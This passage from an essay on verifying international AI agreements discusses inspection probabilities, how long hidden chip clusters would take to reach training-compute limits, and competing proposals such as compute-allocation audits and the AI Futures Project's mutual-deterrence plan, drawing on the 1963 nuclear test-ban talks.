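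This is fast progress. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours on a small desktop computer to prove the same Meta model's processing of 1,000 tokens, and the proof was 93.6 GB. The two tests used different hardware and tasks, so they do not give an exact speedup. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir, 2026) reports that existing proof systems can need hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights.

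### The standard of adequate verification

No combination of these methods can guarantee that an operator is complying. Arms-control negotiators have often aimed for a lower standard, called adequate verification. Under this standard, inspectors may miss smaller violations, but they must be able to detect one large enough to matter in time for the other side to respond.

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept when they negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests in 1963. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more chances to spy. Daley argues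 that both numbers were political judgments about acceptable uncertainty, since no scientist could calculate the right one. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Suppose instruments record 20 suspicious tremors in a year and one is a secret nuclear test. Three randomly chosen inspections have a 15 percent chance of finding it, and seven have a 35 percent chance. If five of the 20 are tests, the chance of finding at least one rises to 60 percent with three inspections and 92 percent with seven. Inspectors with a small quota are therefore much more likely to detect a series of violations than a single one. This is a disadvantage for verifying limits on AI, because one training run might be enough to produce the forbidden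 model.

An inspector also has to find the run before it finishes. For a training run of C FLOP on n hidden chips, the condition is

detection time + response time < C ÷ (n × p × u)

with p and u again being peak speed and utilization. The next table gives the time available at 16 bits and 40 percent utilization.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
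| 10,000 | 3 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A large cluster is easier to find but leaves less time to respond. If states found a hidden site of 10,000 H100s within six months, they would have almost four months left to stop a run that would break a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. With a limit of 10²⁴, the same site would reach the limit in three days, before inspectors could organize a visit. States would then need to keep chips out of hidden sites, or have a response that still works after the model has been trained.

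States also have to agree on how large a violation must be to matter, and that threshold changes as training methods improve. A training run of a size that was once harmless may become dangerous, so a verification system that was adequate when states signed the agreement can become inadequate even if its instruments work as well as before.

### Whether states could rely on it

Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are fairly optimistic about agreements that cover data centers, even though they start from pessimistic assumptions about how difficult verification is. They describe their approaches as workable and argue that research now could reduce the cost and the security concerns. They are less hopeful about mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons, because detailed rules for these would face severe political obstacles. This contrast fits the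 physical evidence, since a large data center stays in one place and needs a lot of power.

The AI Futures Project also thinks verification can support an agreement, but it stresses completeness. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. This applies even to rules that do not mention compute, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally. Lifland therefore proposes that companies begin by reporting how they use all their compute and letting outside auditors check the reports. The argument is sound, but it means every other rule would depend on the quality of those audits.

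In the group's larger plan, *AI 2040*, the United States and China would each be able to destroy the other's AI chips if the agreement broke down. A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and both sides know it. Signs of dangerous AI development would be less clear, and experts would probably disagree about them. In the critic's view, leaders would therefore hesitate to give a rival this power over their economies.

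In its reply, the AI Futures Project says that it deliberately left much of the structure open and would welcome a better one. It argues that research transparency and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even if states had to handle disputes case by case. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection about unclear evidence. A more drastic planned response requires stronger evidence, because a false alarm that makes a company lose a week of computing is tolerable, while one that leads a state to destroy data centers is not.

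The critic also objects that the plan's network taps would let governments read people's conversations with AI systems. The AI Futures Project replies that the plan would still work if operators deleted the records of a much larger share of those conversations. This would protect privacy but leave inspectors with less to examine when an alarm went off.

Daley considers this kind of conflict the central difficulty. Measures that give one state more assurance also expose more of the other's secrets. Better AI tools for analyzing the data increase both, because they help inspectors find violations and also infer things they were not supposed to learn. If access is limited to protect secrets, political opponents at home can point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more. Even if no one sees the weights, combining power and traffic data could reveal how busy a company's service is, when it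 starts a large training run and roughly how big its models are.

Daley suggests that verification may still be useful, and proposes studying a more modest agreement in which states may train large models if they declare the runs in advance and allow monitoring. This would provide warning without capping anyone's capabilities. The evidence also wouldn't need to be as strong as it would for a ban, because an operator could train a large model legally and would have less reason to hide it. Daley warns that a state would still have little interest in joining if it expected a lead in AI to give it a lasting and decisive advantage.
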